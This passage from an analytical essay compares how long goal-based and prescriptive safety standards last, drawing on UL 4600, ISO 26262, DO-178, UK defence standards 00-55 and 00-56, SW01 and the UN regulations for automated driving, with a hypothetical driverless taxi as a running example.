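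| Evidence: brake tests and a survey of who walks in the district | Stays | Stays |
| Indicator: late detections | Stays | Replace, perhaps with late braking |
| Indicator: collisions and near misses | Stays | Stays |

If the company switches to a new detector, it keeps its claims and arguments and mainly has to repeat its tests, whereas switching to a single network means keeping the main claim but rebuilding most of the reasoning below it. The requirement to make a convincing safety case still applies in both cases, but the second change takes far more work.

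The word "detects" causes part of the problem. It seems to describe a goal, but it implies that the vehicle first identifies people and then decides what to do about them. "Avoids hitting pedestrians" doesn't imply this, so it still applies after the design changes, without being reinterpreted.

Clause 8.4.1 has the same weakness. Engineers can measure false negatives and false positives when the perception system produces a list of objects that they can compare with the real scene. Hoss and colleagues focus on tests between perception and planning, where this list is available. A single network does not have to produce such a list. Its developer could train it to report pedestrians as an extra output, but would then have to show that the network uses the same information to steer, because it could otherwise report a pedestrian correctly and still drive towards them. So although UL 4600 does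 not require any particular technology, at least one clause in the 2019 draft fits some designs better than others.

Smaller changes also matter because every software update potentially invalidates earlier driving experience, as Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He suggests that updates may come weekly. If the taxi company retrains its detector every week, it can't repeat every track test, so it needs an argument for why older results still apply. Wagner and Carlan recommend linking each claim to the records that support it, so that software can identify which parts of the safety case a change affects. They admit that building such a system is time-consuming and difficult.

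### ISO 26262 inside the safety case

UL 4600 lets developers use compliance with other standards, including ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, as part of the safety case, so the taxi company doesn't have to argue everything from first principles. Developers can also use different standards for different parts of the vehicle. Koopman expects most teams to use ISO 26262 or MIL-STD-882, the American military standard for system safety, although UL 4600 requires neither.

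Suppose the company claims that the brakes will respond within half a second of a command, even if one component fails. The brake controller runs an ordinary program with a clear specification, and the tables in ISO 26262 suit that kind of software. The company can therefore offer its ISO 26262 records, an independent assessment of them, and brake tests as evidence. Compliance would be much weaker evidence for the claim about detecting pedestrians, because many of the techniques in the tables don't apply to a trained detector. The company must also explain how the two claims fit together, because the taxi has to detect a pedestrian before it can brake for one.

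This arrangement limits the damage when a prescriptive standard goes out of date. The company has to find other evidence for the claims that relied on the outdated part, but it can keep using the rest where it still fits, as with the brakes. Wagner and Carlan also warn developers not to neglect well-known methods in the conventional parts of the vehicle just because machine learning practice is immature.

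### What remains prescriptive

The third edition of UL 4600 is 291 pages long and consists mostly of things to consider. Koopman called it a list of "Did you think of that?" items. They include lightning striking a moving vehicle and pieces of black tyre tread lying on a freshly paved black road. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving division, said that nobody could design a vehicle from the standard, but developers still have to work through its topics.

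UL 4600 also prescribes some of the work, including the hazard log, the safety performance indicators and the safety case itself. Even if engineers found a better way to establish safety than a structured argument, developers would still have to write one to conform.

The lists contain what the contributors knew or could imagine when they wrote them. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), presenting the standard for Edge Case Research, listed emergency responders among the road users a safety case should cover. By August 2023, the San Francisco fire department had reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis. Some robotaxis had stopped because they couldn't handle a situation safely, then blocked emergency vehicles. Koopman and Widen concluded that existing definitions of safety, including those in UL 4600, did not deal adequately with cars that avoid a crash but make other people less safe. Emergency responders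 were already on the list, but engineers needed experience on public roads to understand the problem properly.

A developer usually has to do little more than explain why an outdated prompt doesn't apply. A missing prompt is more dangerous because a hurried team may treat the list as complete. UL tries to prevent this by describing the lists as non-exhaustive and expecting design teams to add topics that matter for their own vehicles. Whether a team does so depends on its imagination and on how demanding its assessor is.

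### Who decides what "safe" means?

UL 4600 defines a safe item as one whose remaining risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". The developer writes the safety case and, as Koopman and Widen acknowledge, is responsible for defining what "safe" might mean. The taxi company could have set its threshold at 5 late detections per 10,000 encounters instead of 2. The rate of 3 in week 6 would then have raised no alarm, although the workers would have been in the same danger.

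The company would at least have to write down the higher threshold and argue for it. In 2020, Koopman emphasized that developers had to follow the standard's rules if they wanted others to believe their explanation. Those rules are a good safeguard against a developer hiding a weak argument or forgetting a hazard, but a poor one against a developer accepting too much risk, because a developer can write a clear, complete and honest safety case for a threshold that most people would reject. In their own framework, Wagner and Carlan advise developers to match their risk criteria to industry practice, regulations and the expectations of society, but UL 4600 itself does not set an acceptable level of risk.

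Koopman and Widen, a law professor, later proposed changing the definition to replace acceptable risk with a set of "safety constraints", which are limits that stakeholders impose on the system. A limit on total risk would usually be one constraint, but a vehicle would have to satisfy all the others too. They describe a hypothetical technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. A developer who counted only total deaths could call it safe, but a constraint on pedestrian deaths would rule it out.

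Koopman and Widen also cite a US recall of cars that the manufacturer had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. They argue that even if this reduced rear-end collisions, people would probably still see it as an unreasonable risk because the cars would be breaking traffic law automatically. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, compares the car industry's usual definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, to calling food non-toxic. People want food that is edible, which is a higher standard.

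The proposal would make it harder for a developer to define safety by a single convenient number, but the developer would still control the definition unless somebody else chose the stakeholders and constraints. Koopman and Widen leave open how to bring their definitions into law, and under a voluntary standard the developer would still make those choices. A regulator could set the limit on late detections itself, or refuse to let the taxis operate until the company had justified its own limit.

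## Have goal-based standards lasted longer in practice?

UL replaced the first edition of UL 4600, a goal-based standard, after less than two years. ISO kept the first edition of the prescriptive software tables in ISO 26262 for seven years, and will have kept the second for at least eight by the time a third appears. The longer gaps between ISO's editions are poor evidence that the tables still worked, because car makers adopted neural networks during those years and many of the techniques in the tables didn't fit them.

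### What counts as lasting

One could measure how long a standard lasts by the years between editions, by how much of the text the publisher had to change, or by whether developers could use a new method without waiting for an amendment. These measures can give different results. UL 4600 has had short-lived editions, but a taxi company that replaces its pedestrian detector can supply new evidence without waiting for an amendment. ISO's tables stayed the same for years, but developers who switched to neural networks had to justify departing from them.

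The amount of rewriting can also mislead. Defence Standard 00-56 (now written 00-056) sets safety management requirements for companies that supply the British armed forces. The main change in its eighth issue, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), was to turn every "should" into "shall". The ministry did this to avoid "commercial ambiguity" in contracts, but a count of altered clauses would make it look like a major overhaul.

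The number of editions a standard goes through depends partly on administrative rules. DE&S's *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015), a bulletin from the ministry's purchasing organisation, announced that any change to a defence standard would from then on produce a new issue. Previously, the ministry could publish an amendment and keep the old issue number. The bulletin also let existing projects stay on the issue named in their contracts, so a standard can remain in use after its replacement appears.

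Frequent revision may therefore mean that a standard is well maintained or that it is ageing, and the reasons for the changes matter more than their number. A requirement has aged if the publisher deletes it because engineers can no longer carry it out. If the publisher adds a hazard that nobody had thought of, the rest of the standard may still be sound.

### UL 4600's three editions

UL published the first edition of UL 4600 on 1 April 2020, the second on 15 March 2022 and the third on 17 March 2023. The third edition was still the most recent in June 2026 and had lasted longer than the first two combined.

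UL's public summaries give the topics of the changes without the new wording, so the following sorting is approximate.

| Kind of change | Second edition (2022) | Third edition (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| What developers must show | Revised requirements for the safety case, hazards and risks; new requirement on getting out of the vehicle | New requirements on behaviour after an incident; safety case framework revised for trucks |
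| Technical topics and examples | Revised requirements for sensors and object tracking | Examples about trucks |
| Scope | No change listed | Driverless trucks added |
| Checking and definitions | Revised assessment requirements; new terminology | More precise definition of one form of safety performance indicator |

Some of these changes filled gaps in the original standard. According to UL, the second edition added a requirement that occupants be able to get out safely, on demand and without conditions. Passengers needed this in 2020 as much as in 2022, so the addition was not a response to new technology. The requirements on what a vehicle does after an incident, which UL (2023) lists among the changes in the third edition, probably also filled an original gap.

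One would expect new technology to cause trouble for the requirements on sensors and object tracking (following the same object from one moment to the next), and UL revised both sets in 2022. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* describes the changes in that edition as improving clarity, consistency, depth and breadth. That could cover anything from a better example to the removal of an outdated assumption, so these revisions can't be counted as evidence for or against the standard. Neither summary lists a requirement that UL withdrew because engineers had changed their methods.

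Trucks provide a better test. UL wrote the first edition as a general framework, with light road vehicles as the worked example, and did not specifically try to supply long prompt lists for anything else. It then set up a separate panel to write a truck standard, UL 4600-2. According to UL Standards & Engagement, the panel's members decided that trucks and cars were too similar to need separate standards, so the organisation merged the two panels. It covered trucks in the third edition by adding trucking-specific examples.

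The main requirements could cover a new kind of vehicle while the examples needed additions, which is roughly what one would expect if general requirements last longer than lists of particulars. However, UL also revised the safety case framework to support trucks, so the general part changed too. Trucks are also a new use for driverless technology, not a new way of building it. The harder test will come if many developers adopt a single network from camera to steering, because the clause on perception errors is written for vehicles that produce a list of objects.

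The new definition of a safety performance indicator moved the standard slightly towards prescription. UL defined one "preferred" form more precisely and left room for others. By 2023 the panel had three more years of experience than was available for the first edition, and could recommend a particular form with more confidence.

### Why DO-178B lasted nineteen years

RTCA published DO-178B, its guidance on aircraft software, in 1992 and replaced it with DO-178C in 2011. People usually call DO-178B prescriptive, yet it lasted nineteen years, far longer than any edition of the goal-based standard UL 4600 has.

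One likely reason is that much of the guidance concerns results that don't depend on a particular programming technique. DO-178B was therefore less prescriptive than its reputation suggests, and less tied to particular techniques than ISO's tables are.

In 2011, RTCA put guidance on newer techniques into separate supplements. DO-331 covers model-based development, in which engineers design software as a model and often generate code from it. DO-332 covers object-oriented programming, which organises a program around units that combine data with the operations on them. DO-333 covers formal methods, which use mathematics to specify software and prove things about it. A companion document, DO-330, covers the tools that engineers use to build and check software. Only teams that use a technique need to apply its supplement, alongside the main guidance. RTCA can therefore add a technique without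 rewriting the main guidance, though none of the 2011 supplements covers machine learning.

The supplements are also evidence that DO-178B had become dated. Object-oriented programming was already common in the 1990s, but RTCA did not publish its supplement on it until 2011. An edition can remain in use for a long time while developers wait for guidance, improvise or avoid a new technique.

Developers also had good reason to stay with the old edition. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, let developers keep using DO-178B when they adapted existing software for a new application (*Review and amendment of Part 13 Sections 1.7 and 1.8*, 2015). It reasoned that switching to another standard could introduce errors because the team would be working with unfamiliar processes.

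This permission applied only if the software did not need a higher level of assurance than before and the team did not add a technique that had its own DO-178C supplement. A team that did add one had to apply DO-178C to the affected parts and argue in the safety case that the change had not affected the rest. DO-178B thus remained acceptable largely where methods had stayed the same. It lasted partly because its objectives were well chosen, but also because the industry had strong reasons to change slowly. Its long life is therefore weak evidence that a similar standard would last among developers who change their methods every year.

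### The defence standard that came back

The Ministry of Defence is a closer comparison because it tried both approaches. In 1991 it issued two interim standards, 00-55 on safety-critical software and 00-56 on hazard analysis. Standard 00-55 called for formal methods, which many engineers thought impractical for large programs. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* describes the standards, especially 00-55, as an important forum for the fears and aspirations of British safety software engineers. The ministry revised 00-56 in December 1996 and 00-55 in August 1997.

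The UK Ministry of Defence made Defence Standard 00-56 goal-based in December 2004 and declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005. Bishop and colleagues had already described parts of both standards as goal-based in 2001, so this was not a clean break. They had also warned that some contractors struggled to write reasonable arguments or find convincing evidence, and that a full change of approach might take several years.

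Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, recalls that people expected 00-56 to provide guidance on software once 00-55 had gone, but that this guidance "proved elusive" despite several attempts. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, report that the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter's project team had difficulty determining whether the engine control and cockpit display software was safe. The goal-based standard let the team judge the software in its context, but gave little clear guidance on how.

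The ministry first tried to fill the gap without returning to prescription. It commissioned a Standard of Best Practice, published in August 2009, which set out for managers what a software safety argument should contain. The argument had to show that the safety requirements were complete and accurate, that the software met them, and that engineers could trace them from the original hazards to the code. It also had to show that the software and its development were of good enough quality for the evidence to be trustworthy. Menon and colleagues left out explicit guidance for software developers because they thought it would conflict with the goal-based approach.

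Jolliffe reports that 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards after its withdrawal. The ministry also wanted clarity and consistency when it bought software, and decided to reissue the standard. It published an interim issue in December 2014 and revised it in 2016 and 2021. In 2015 the MAA still accepted the 1997 issue for systems originally built under it.

The revived 00-55 is very different from the 1997 issue. It has five objectives, which DE&S summarised in its bulletin. In plainer words, developers must

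- define safety requirements that address the software's part in each hazard;
- preserve those requirements as they break them down into smaller ones;
- show that the software meets them;
- find and deal with unintended behaviour that emerges along the way; and
- provide more confidence where the software contributes more to the risk.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021) relies on methods set out elsewhere. Its preferred route is for the contractor to adopt an established open standard, such as DO-178, and add whatever military use requires. The contractor may propose another route but has to justify it.

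With this arrangement, the ministry doesn't have to maintain its own list of techniques, but 00-55 then depends on the standards that contractors borrow. If none of them covers a new technology, the contractor has to devise a strategy and get a safety committee to agree to it. The ministry wants the standard to apply to all current and emerging technologies, but admits that "it is unlikely that this can ever be fully achieved".

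The layers can also be hard to reconcile. Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding safety engineering practice* that contractors must comply with the detailed clauses, the objectives, the chosen open standard and the extra military requirements. They found it unclear how complying with the other three would achieve the objectives.

The UK Ministry of Defence kept its 00-56 standard goal-based, and its stated reasons for revising it had little to do with new technology. The 2007 issue, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, updated the text for clarity and removed the standard's interim status. The 2015 issue added notes, contract templates and guidance on integrity. In 2023, the ministry changed "should" to "shall".

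The goal-based 00-56 looks less durable than its predecessor, though, if we count issues. The 1996 issue lasted eight years, whereas the ministry published six issues between December 2004 and October 2023, or one about every four years. The 2015 numbering policy may explain part of the difference. The reasons for the changes suggest that the standard's goals lasted well but that it needed repeated work before people could use it in contracts. The ministry's failure was to remove its software methods before buyers and suppliers had a workable substitute.

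### SW01 and its four objectives

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had a similar problem with air traffic control software and responded with SW01, which set out four assurance objectives. Bishop and colleagues explained these objectives while the rule was still a draft. Suppose a program must warn a controller within two seconds when two aircraft are on course to pass too close.

- Requirements validity means showing that the requirements are right and complete. The developer has to justify the two seconds, and also say how accurate the warning must be and what happens when the system is overloaded.
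- Requirements satisfaction means showing that the finished program does what the requirements say, for instance through timing tests on busy traffic.
- Requirements traceability means showing where the design and code carry out each requirement, and that nothing else in the program interferes. A new weather display must not slow down the warning.
- Configuration consistency means showing that all the evidence comes from a known version of the program and its adaptation data, such as the settings for a particular airport.

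Design decisions can add requirements. If the developer chooses an operating system that sometimes pauses the program to do other work, that pause becomes a hazard. The developer then has to write a requirement to control the hazard and show that the program meets it.

None of the objectives names a programming language, a test or a tool, but they still rest on assumptions about how people build software. A developer can record which version of a neural network produced each test result, but can't easily point to the part of the network that implements a given requirement. Traceability would therefore need a new interpretation if developers used machine learning for the warning, much as "detects" did for the driverless taxi.

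The CAA made SW01, a goal-based rule, mandatory in December 2002, and CAA's *CAP 670* (2019), its collection of air traffic safety requirements, still included it in June 2019, more than sixteen years later. But operators had equipment that predated the rule, and they needed a structured argument to exempt a change from it. CAA's *Guidance on Reasoning that SW 01 does not apply to a Change* (2009) sets out arguments they could use, for example that they had replaced hardware without affecting safety-related software.

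Meanwhile, European air traffic rules changed. Britain still belonged to the European system when Regulation 2017/373 repealed an earlier regulation on software assurance. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, then proposed acceptable means of compliance based on the old requirements, to ensure a smooth transition and a common set of measures across providers. EASA explained that several stakeholders, "especially authorities", had asked for more material on software.

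As with 00-55, some of the demand for detail came from those who had to approve or buy the software. One respondent to EASA's consultation objected that the proposed means of compliance made it too hard for anyone to create an alternative. If that is right, a legally optional method can be almost compulsory in practice. EASA replied that it was trying to provide a means of compliance, not to prompt developers to manage alternatives.

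It is less clear whether the European material replaced SW01 in Britain, because the CAA was still amending CAP 670 in September 2023, after Britain had left the European system. Some of SW01's content did survive in similar form. The SW01 draft listed seven aspects of software behaviour that a requirement might need to cover, and five of them reappear in EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ATS* (2019): timing, accuracy, robustness, use of computing resources and tolerance of overload. This doesn't prove that EASA took them from SW01, since both could have drawn on wider engineering practice.

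SW01, the ministry's 2009 guidance and the revived 00-55 also include the ideas of valid requirements, traceability and satisfaction. These goals have lasted longer than several of the documents that contained them. However, the agreement between the documents is not fully independent, because Hawkins co-wrote the paper on the 2009 guidance, and Osborne and colleagues trace the objectives of 00-55 to principles that Hawkins and others published in 2013.

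### How far the comparison can go

| Standard | Approach | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 Part 6 | Mostly prescriptive | 2011, 2018; next edition 2027 at the earliest |
| DO-178 | Mixed, though often called prescriptive | DO-178B 1992; DO-178C 2011 |
| UL 4600 | Mostly goal-based | 2020, 2022, 2023 |
| Defence Standard 00-55 | Largely prescriptive at first; mixed since its return | 1991, 1997; obsolete 2005; returned 2014; revised 2016 and 2021 |
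| Defence Standard 00-56 | Goal-based since 2004 | 1991, 1996, 2004, 2007, 2015, 2023, and two other issues after 2007 |
| SW01 | Goal-based | Mandatory from 2002; still listed in 2019 |

The dates alone don't support the idea that goal-based standards last longer. DO-178B went longest without replacement, and UL 4600 had the shortest-lived editions. The reasons for revision are more favourable to goal-based standards. UL and the ministry mostly reported filling gaps, widening the scope or making the wording clearer, whereas ISO's tables included techniques that engineers could not apply to a neural network. But publishers choose how to describe their own revisions, and they may prefer to say that they clarified a requirement than to admit that it was outdated.

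Six standards are also too few to separate the effect of their wording from the effect of their industries. Driverless car developers were still working out their basic methods in 2020, while makers of aircraft software had decades of practice. Nobody can observe whether a goal-based standard for aircraft would have lasted thirty years, or whether a prescriptive one for driverless cars would have failed within months.

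Whether a standard is compulsory also affects its revision record. If a clause in UL 4600 doesn't suit a developer's vehicle, the developer can ignore the standard, and UL may never hear about the problem. A company that must satisfy SW01 or a defence contract has a reason to complain. The compulsory standard may then be revised more often because more people depend on it.

The Ministry of Defence's switch to goal-based standards is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the ministry bought similar equipment before and after it. Its experience is evidence against relying on goals alone for software, but it doesn't show that keeping the old 00-55 would have worked better. Developers were also new to writing safety arguments, and with more practice they might have managed without the revived standard.

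In *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, Rae and McDermid (2012) asked whether there was an empirical basis for preferring either approach and reached no definitive conclusion. They traced the preference to different "worldviews", or assumptions about how safety works. For example, someone who thinks developers understand their own systems best will tend to favour goals, while someone who doubts that most developers can build a sound safety argument will want the standard to name the methods. Rae and McDermid argued that the benefits and pitfalls of goal-based regulation depend on whether the assumptions behind it hold.

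The evidence for named methods is no stronger. Osborne and colleagues observe that committee members chose the techniques in IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, using their own judgement rather than by evaluating data. They leave open whether engineers produce safe designs because they follow a standard or because they care enough about safety. A fairer test of durability would follow one new technique through several standards at once, and record how long developers waited for an amendment, what assessors accepted in the meantime and how the resulting systems performed.

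## Why did the UN choose a safety case for driverless vehicles?

The United Nations has written two generations of rules for automated driving. Both came from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In June 2020 the World Forum adopted UN Regulation 157, which set fixed conditions for one automated function. On 24 June 2026 it adopted two closely related regulations for systems that do all the driving while switched on. Manufacturers must justify these systems with a safety case.

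### A speed limit written into the rule

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes within its lane while the driver stays ready to take over. The 2020 version limited the function to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. In practice that mostly meant motorway traffic jams. In June 2022 the World Forum raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes, effective January 2023.

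Until then, a manufacturer couldn't get approval under Regulation 157 for a system that drove at 100 km/h, however strong its evidence. Governments probably chose a low limit because they had little experience of the technology, and raised it once they had more, so this isn't a clear case of a rule going out of date.

Regulation 157 is not purely prescriptive either, because it has provisions on the manufacturer's safety management system, the company's documented procedures for finding, reducing and monitoring risk. These provisions have needed attention as well as the fixed numbers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that publishes and summarises UN vehicle documents, the UN working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments on safety management systems in September 2026.

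### Ninety rules that assumed a driver

Many older UN rules contained provisions that took a driver for granted. When the World Forum discussed how to find such provisions, the American representative suggested first identifying the relevant regulations and then examining any requirements and tests linked to drivers. The World Forum asked its working parties to screen their regulations by March 2023, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. By March 2026, expert groups had 93 proposed amendments to existing regulations, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A status report from three months later, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), gives 92 proposals across 88 regulations.

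The groups settled issues including test modes, the monitoring of passengers and the roles of the people in the vehicle. These issues may have arisen because the vehicles lack a driver or a driver's controls. An inspector who wants to test the brakes of a car without a pedal needs another way to command a stop. In a bus without a driver, nobody is there to see that a passenger has fallen. If a rule gives the driver a duty, somebody has to decide who takes it over when there is no driver.

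The working party on crash protection adopted 18 of the proposals at one session in December 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2025). They affected rules on door latches, seat belts and crash tests, as well as Regulation 12, which protects drivers from the steering mechanism in a crash and so assumes a driver and a steering wheel. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), the whole series is meant to let the rules apply to automated vehicles, "including those without manual controls".

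The number of amendments shows how widespread the assumption was, but not how outdated the rules were. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that UNECE called the changes clarifications that keep the existing regulations applicable. Seat belts still have to hold and brakes still have to stop the vehicle. But adopting the changes took more than three years from the screening deadline.

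Rewriting these rules as goals would not necessarily have prevented the problem, because a rule can require a result, such as a maximum stopping distance, and still become unusable if the test begins with a driver pressing a pedal. The United States, which writes its own vehicle standards, faced the same question. Its road safety agency, NHTSA, evaluated 81 of those standards to see how they apply to unconventional designs, according to its *Notice and Request for Comment*.

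### Two regulations and a shared approach

The new rules are UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which have much the same content but belong to different treaties. Under the 1958 agreement behind Regulation 185, a national authority approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and other member countries recognise the approval. Under the 1998 agreement behind the Global Technical Regulation, each country decides through its own procedures whether to put the text into national law. The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement, and its manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval.

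The United Nations (2026) notified governments that they had six months from 30 July to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, but that was wrong for this regulation.

In March 2026 Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the drafts put less weight than ordinary vehicle rules on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. They put more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its reporting once the vehicles are on the road.

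The UN most likely chose a safety case because nobody knew how to write adequate tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most car makers selling in the United States, quotes NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards "do not yet exist". The UN also wanted to act early, when regulators have little established practice to turn into a test. François Guichard, the secretary of the working party on automated vehicles, said in The Star's *UN* (2024) that settling the rules before the vehicles arrived matched what the UN had done for electric cars.

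A safety case can also cover many kinds of vehicle. Regulation 185 applies to cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, and each manufacturer specifies the conditions in which its vehicles will drive. Tests designed for lane keeping on a motorway would reveal little about a shuttle in a city centre.

### What a manufacturer must supply

The regulations do require some results. The draft Global Technical Regulation required a system to perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" and to be free of unreasonable risk. Another clause stated that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause collisions". But the draft set no numerical performance requirements and required no particular technology, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the American law firm Sidley.

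To show that it meets these goals, a manufacturer needs a safety management system that covers development, production, deployment and use on the road. Independent auditors from inside and outside the company must check the system periodically. It must also control the safety requirements that the manufacturer passes to its suppliers.

The manufacturer must then show that its test environments are credible. It must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and explain the limits of each. A test with a simulated pedestrian is useful evidence only if the simulated camera records the pedestrian much as a real camera would. The draft's simulation requirements also covered the qualifications of individual staff, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation called "extremely prescriptive".

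The safety case brings the results together, as in UL 4600. The manufacturer describes the system and the conditions it is meant for, identifies the hazards and argues that the remaining risk is reasonable. An independent reviewer must examine the case, though the draft did not specify whether the reviewer could work for the manufacturer.

Regulation 185 is more specific about how to choose the tests. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes clauses that require the manufacturer to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets" it used to decide that its tests covered the intended driving conditions well enough. The taxi company imagined earlier, whose detector missed workers in yellow clothing, would have to explain how it chose its test scenarios and why it thought they included enough building sites. It could still set its own target, as under UL 4600, but an approval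 authority would have to accept that target.

Real-world driving is one of the three kinds of testing that count, but high mileage alone doesn't show that a vehicle has encountered the right situations. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring this coverage, concludes more broadly that miles driven are not evidence, but the clauses it quotes support only the narrower point.

After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes prompt notification of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. Each vehicle also needs a data recorder. Two of the draft's triggers for a report were an injury that needed medical attention and damage that required the vehicle to be towed. Neither would have required the taxi company to report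 its late detections, which hurt nobody.

### Detail below the goals

Governments began adding detail before the regulations were finished, in a guidance and interpretation document that sets the regulatory text beside explanations and examples. A May 2026 draft was meant to support the requirements "without introducing new obligations" (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Some governments wanted to complete the document early, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their own consultations. The World Forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026), after Regulation 185 takes effect.

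The guidance is legally optional, but manufacturers may find it hard to propose anything else, as with Europe's accepted methods for air traffic software.

China's representative told the working party in January 2026 that the corresponding Chinese regulation was based on the UN draft but had additional and more detailed provisions. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the shared goals and still have to meet separate national requirements.

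By October 2026, governments were also discussing changes to the regulations themselves. The table lists some of the proposals that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, grouped by apparent cause.

| Proposal | From | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable criteria for reportable events, leading safety performance indicators and a recovery plan for failures across a fleet | European Commission | Gaps and vague wording |
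| A gradual handover to a person who is physically able to operate the controls | Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council | Gaps and ambiguity |
| Definitions for terms such as "area of operation", and a better match between requirements and the checks on them | United Kingdom | Drafting problems |
| Possible requirements for end-to-end systems | Japan | New technology |

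The Commission's indicators would help with cases like the late detections. The Commission presented research on a data set with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, in which the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well. This indicator scored 0.883 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect indicator scores 1. If governments made it compulsory, the regulation would prescribe a particular measurement as well as the duty to monitor safety.

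Most of these changes would fill gaps or correct wording, so they are not evidence that the regulations are already out of date. One formal proposal to amend the Global Technical Regulation only corrects cross-references and changes spellings, such as "organisation" to "organization".

Japan's proposal matters more to whether the requirements survive technical change. End-to-end systems, which drive with a single neural network, make it harder to see why a vehicle acted as it did, reproduce a failure or find its cause. Japan suggested identifying the problems first, then discussing whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then drafting amendments.

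A duty to explain causes could be especially difficult for developers of end-to-end systems. In May 2026 SAE, the engineering standards organisation, proposed that manufacturers provide a root cause analysis when their system is involved in a collision during testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The developer of a conventional system might trace a crash to a detector that missed a cyclist, while the developer of an end-to-end system might learn only that the network fails more often at dusk. Authorities could differ on whether that counts as a root cause.

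Nobody can yet tell whether the new regulations will last. Regulation 185 is not in force, so no manufacturer has had to keep an approval under it through a change of technology. According to GlobalAutoRegs, governments expect at least two rounds of amendments in the next phase, with final drafts due by January 2029. If those amendments include rules for end-to-end systems, it will matter whether manufacturers could get such systems approved before those rules were added.

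### What approval authorities must judge

An inspector can check a 60 km/h limit by driving the car, but under Regulation 185 the authority has to audit the manufacturer's safety management system, judge whether its simulations are credible and assess the safety case. It must decide, for example, whether the tests give "reasonable coverage of foreseeable operating conditions". It can also run its own tests to confirm the manufacturer's results.

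Two competent authorities could disagree about what is reasonable. Other countries also recognise each authority's approvals. When Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also applied to authorities that receive an approval, the British representative replied that they applied only to authorities that grant one. Smaller countries therefore don't each need a team of specialists, but one weak assessment could put a vehicle on roads in many countries.

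The text itself can make the work harder. In October the United Kingdom listed requirements without matching instructions for assessors, and instructions without a matching requirement. A new series of workshops, which began on 15 October 2026, lets governments and industry compare interpretations.

Supporters think this extra work is worthwhile. Siddartha Khastgir (2026), in *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, praised the regulation for being neutral about technology and for including continuous learning from deployment. He has a stake in the regulation, because his group at the University of Warwick contributed research to it. Car makers feared that countries with different rules might block vehicles developed for another market, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports. Consumer Reports argues that combining a management system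 with a safety case helps keep safety claims current when developers update their software.

Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation object, however, that there is no agreed way to measure a vehicle against a competent and careful driver. The Alliance recommends developing objective tests based on driving scenarios and relying on "the absence of unreasonable risk" until then. That phrase is more familiar to American lawyers but no easier to measure. The Alliance also warns that extensive documentation can freeze specifications and slow improvements. If so, a manufacturer might put off a safer design because it would have to rewrite its safety case, even though the regulation allows the change.

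The two organisations disagree about who should check the safety case. Consumer Reports wants an independent assessment in the United States, because otherwise the manufacturer alone would decide whether its vehicle was safe enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation opposes review before deployment there, and says no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft called for. Its members would benefit from lighter checks, but the warning also applies to the countries that approve vehicles in advance. They will need assessors who can find weaknesses in an argument that the manufacturer's engineers spent years preparing.

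## Are goal-based requirements harder to audit?

An auditor of aircraft software, driverless taxis or an AI company may have to confirm that the developer has produced everything a standard requires, judge whether that material shows the system is safe, and compare the developer with others. A standard can make one of these tasks easy and another hard, as the two rules for a dangerous cliff show.

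| Task | "Build a rail one metre high" | "Stop people falling" |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the required items exist | Measure the rail | Check that the owner has written a justification |
| Judge whether they show safety | Find out whether a rail of that height stops people, which the rule doesn't ask | Decide whether the justification is sound for this cliff |
| Compare owners | Compare the rails, which reveals little if the cliffs differ | Weigh one owner's hedge against another's diverted footpath |

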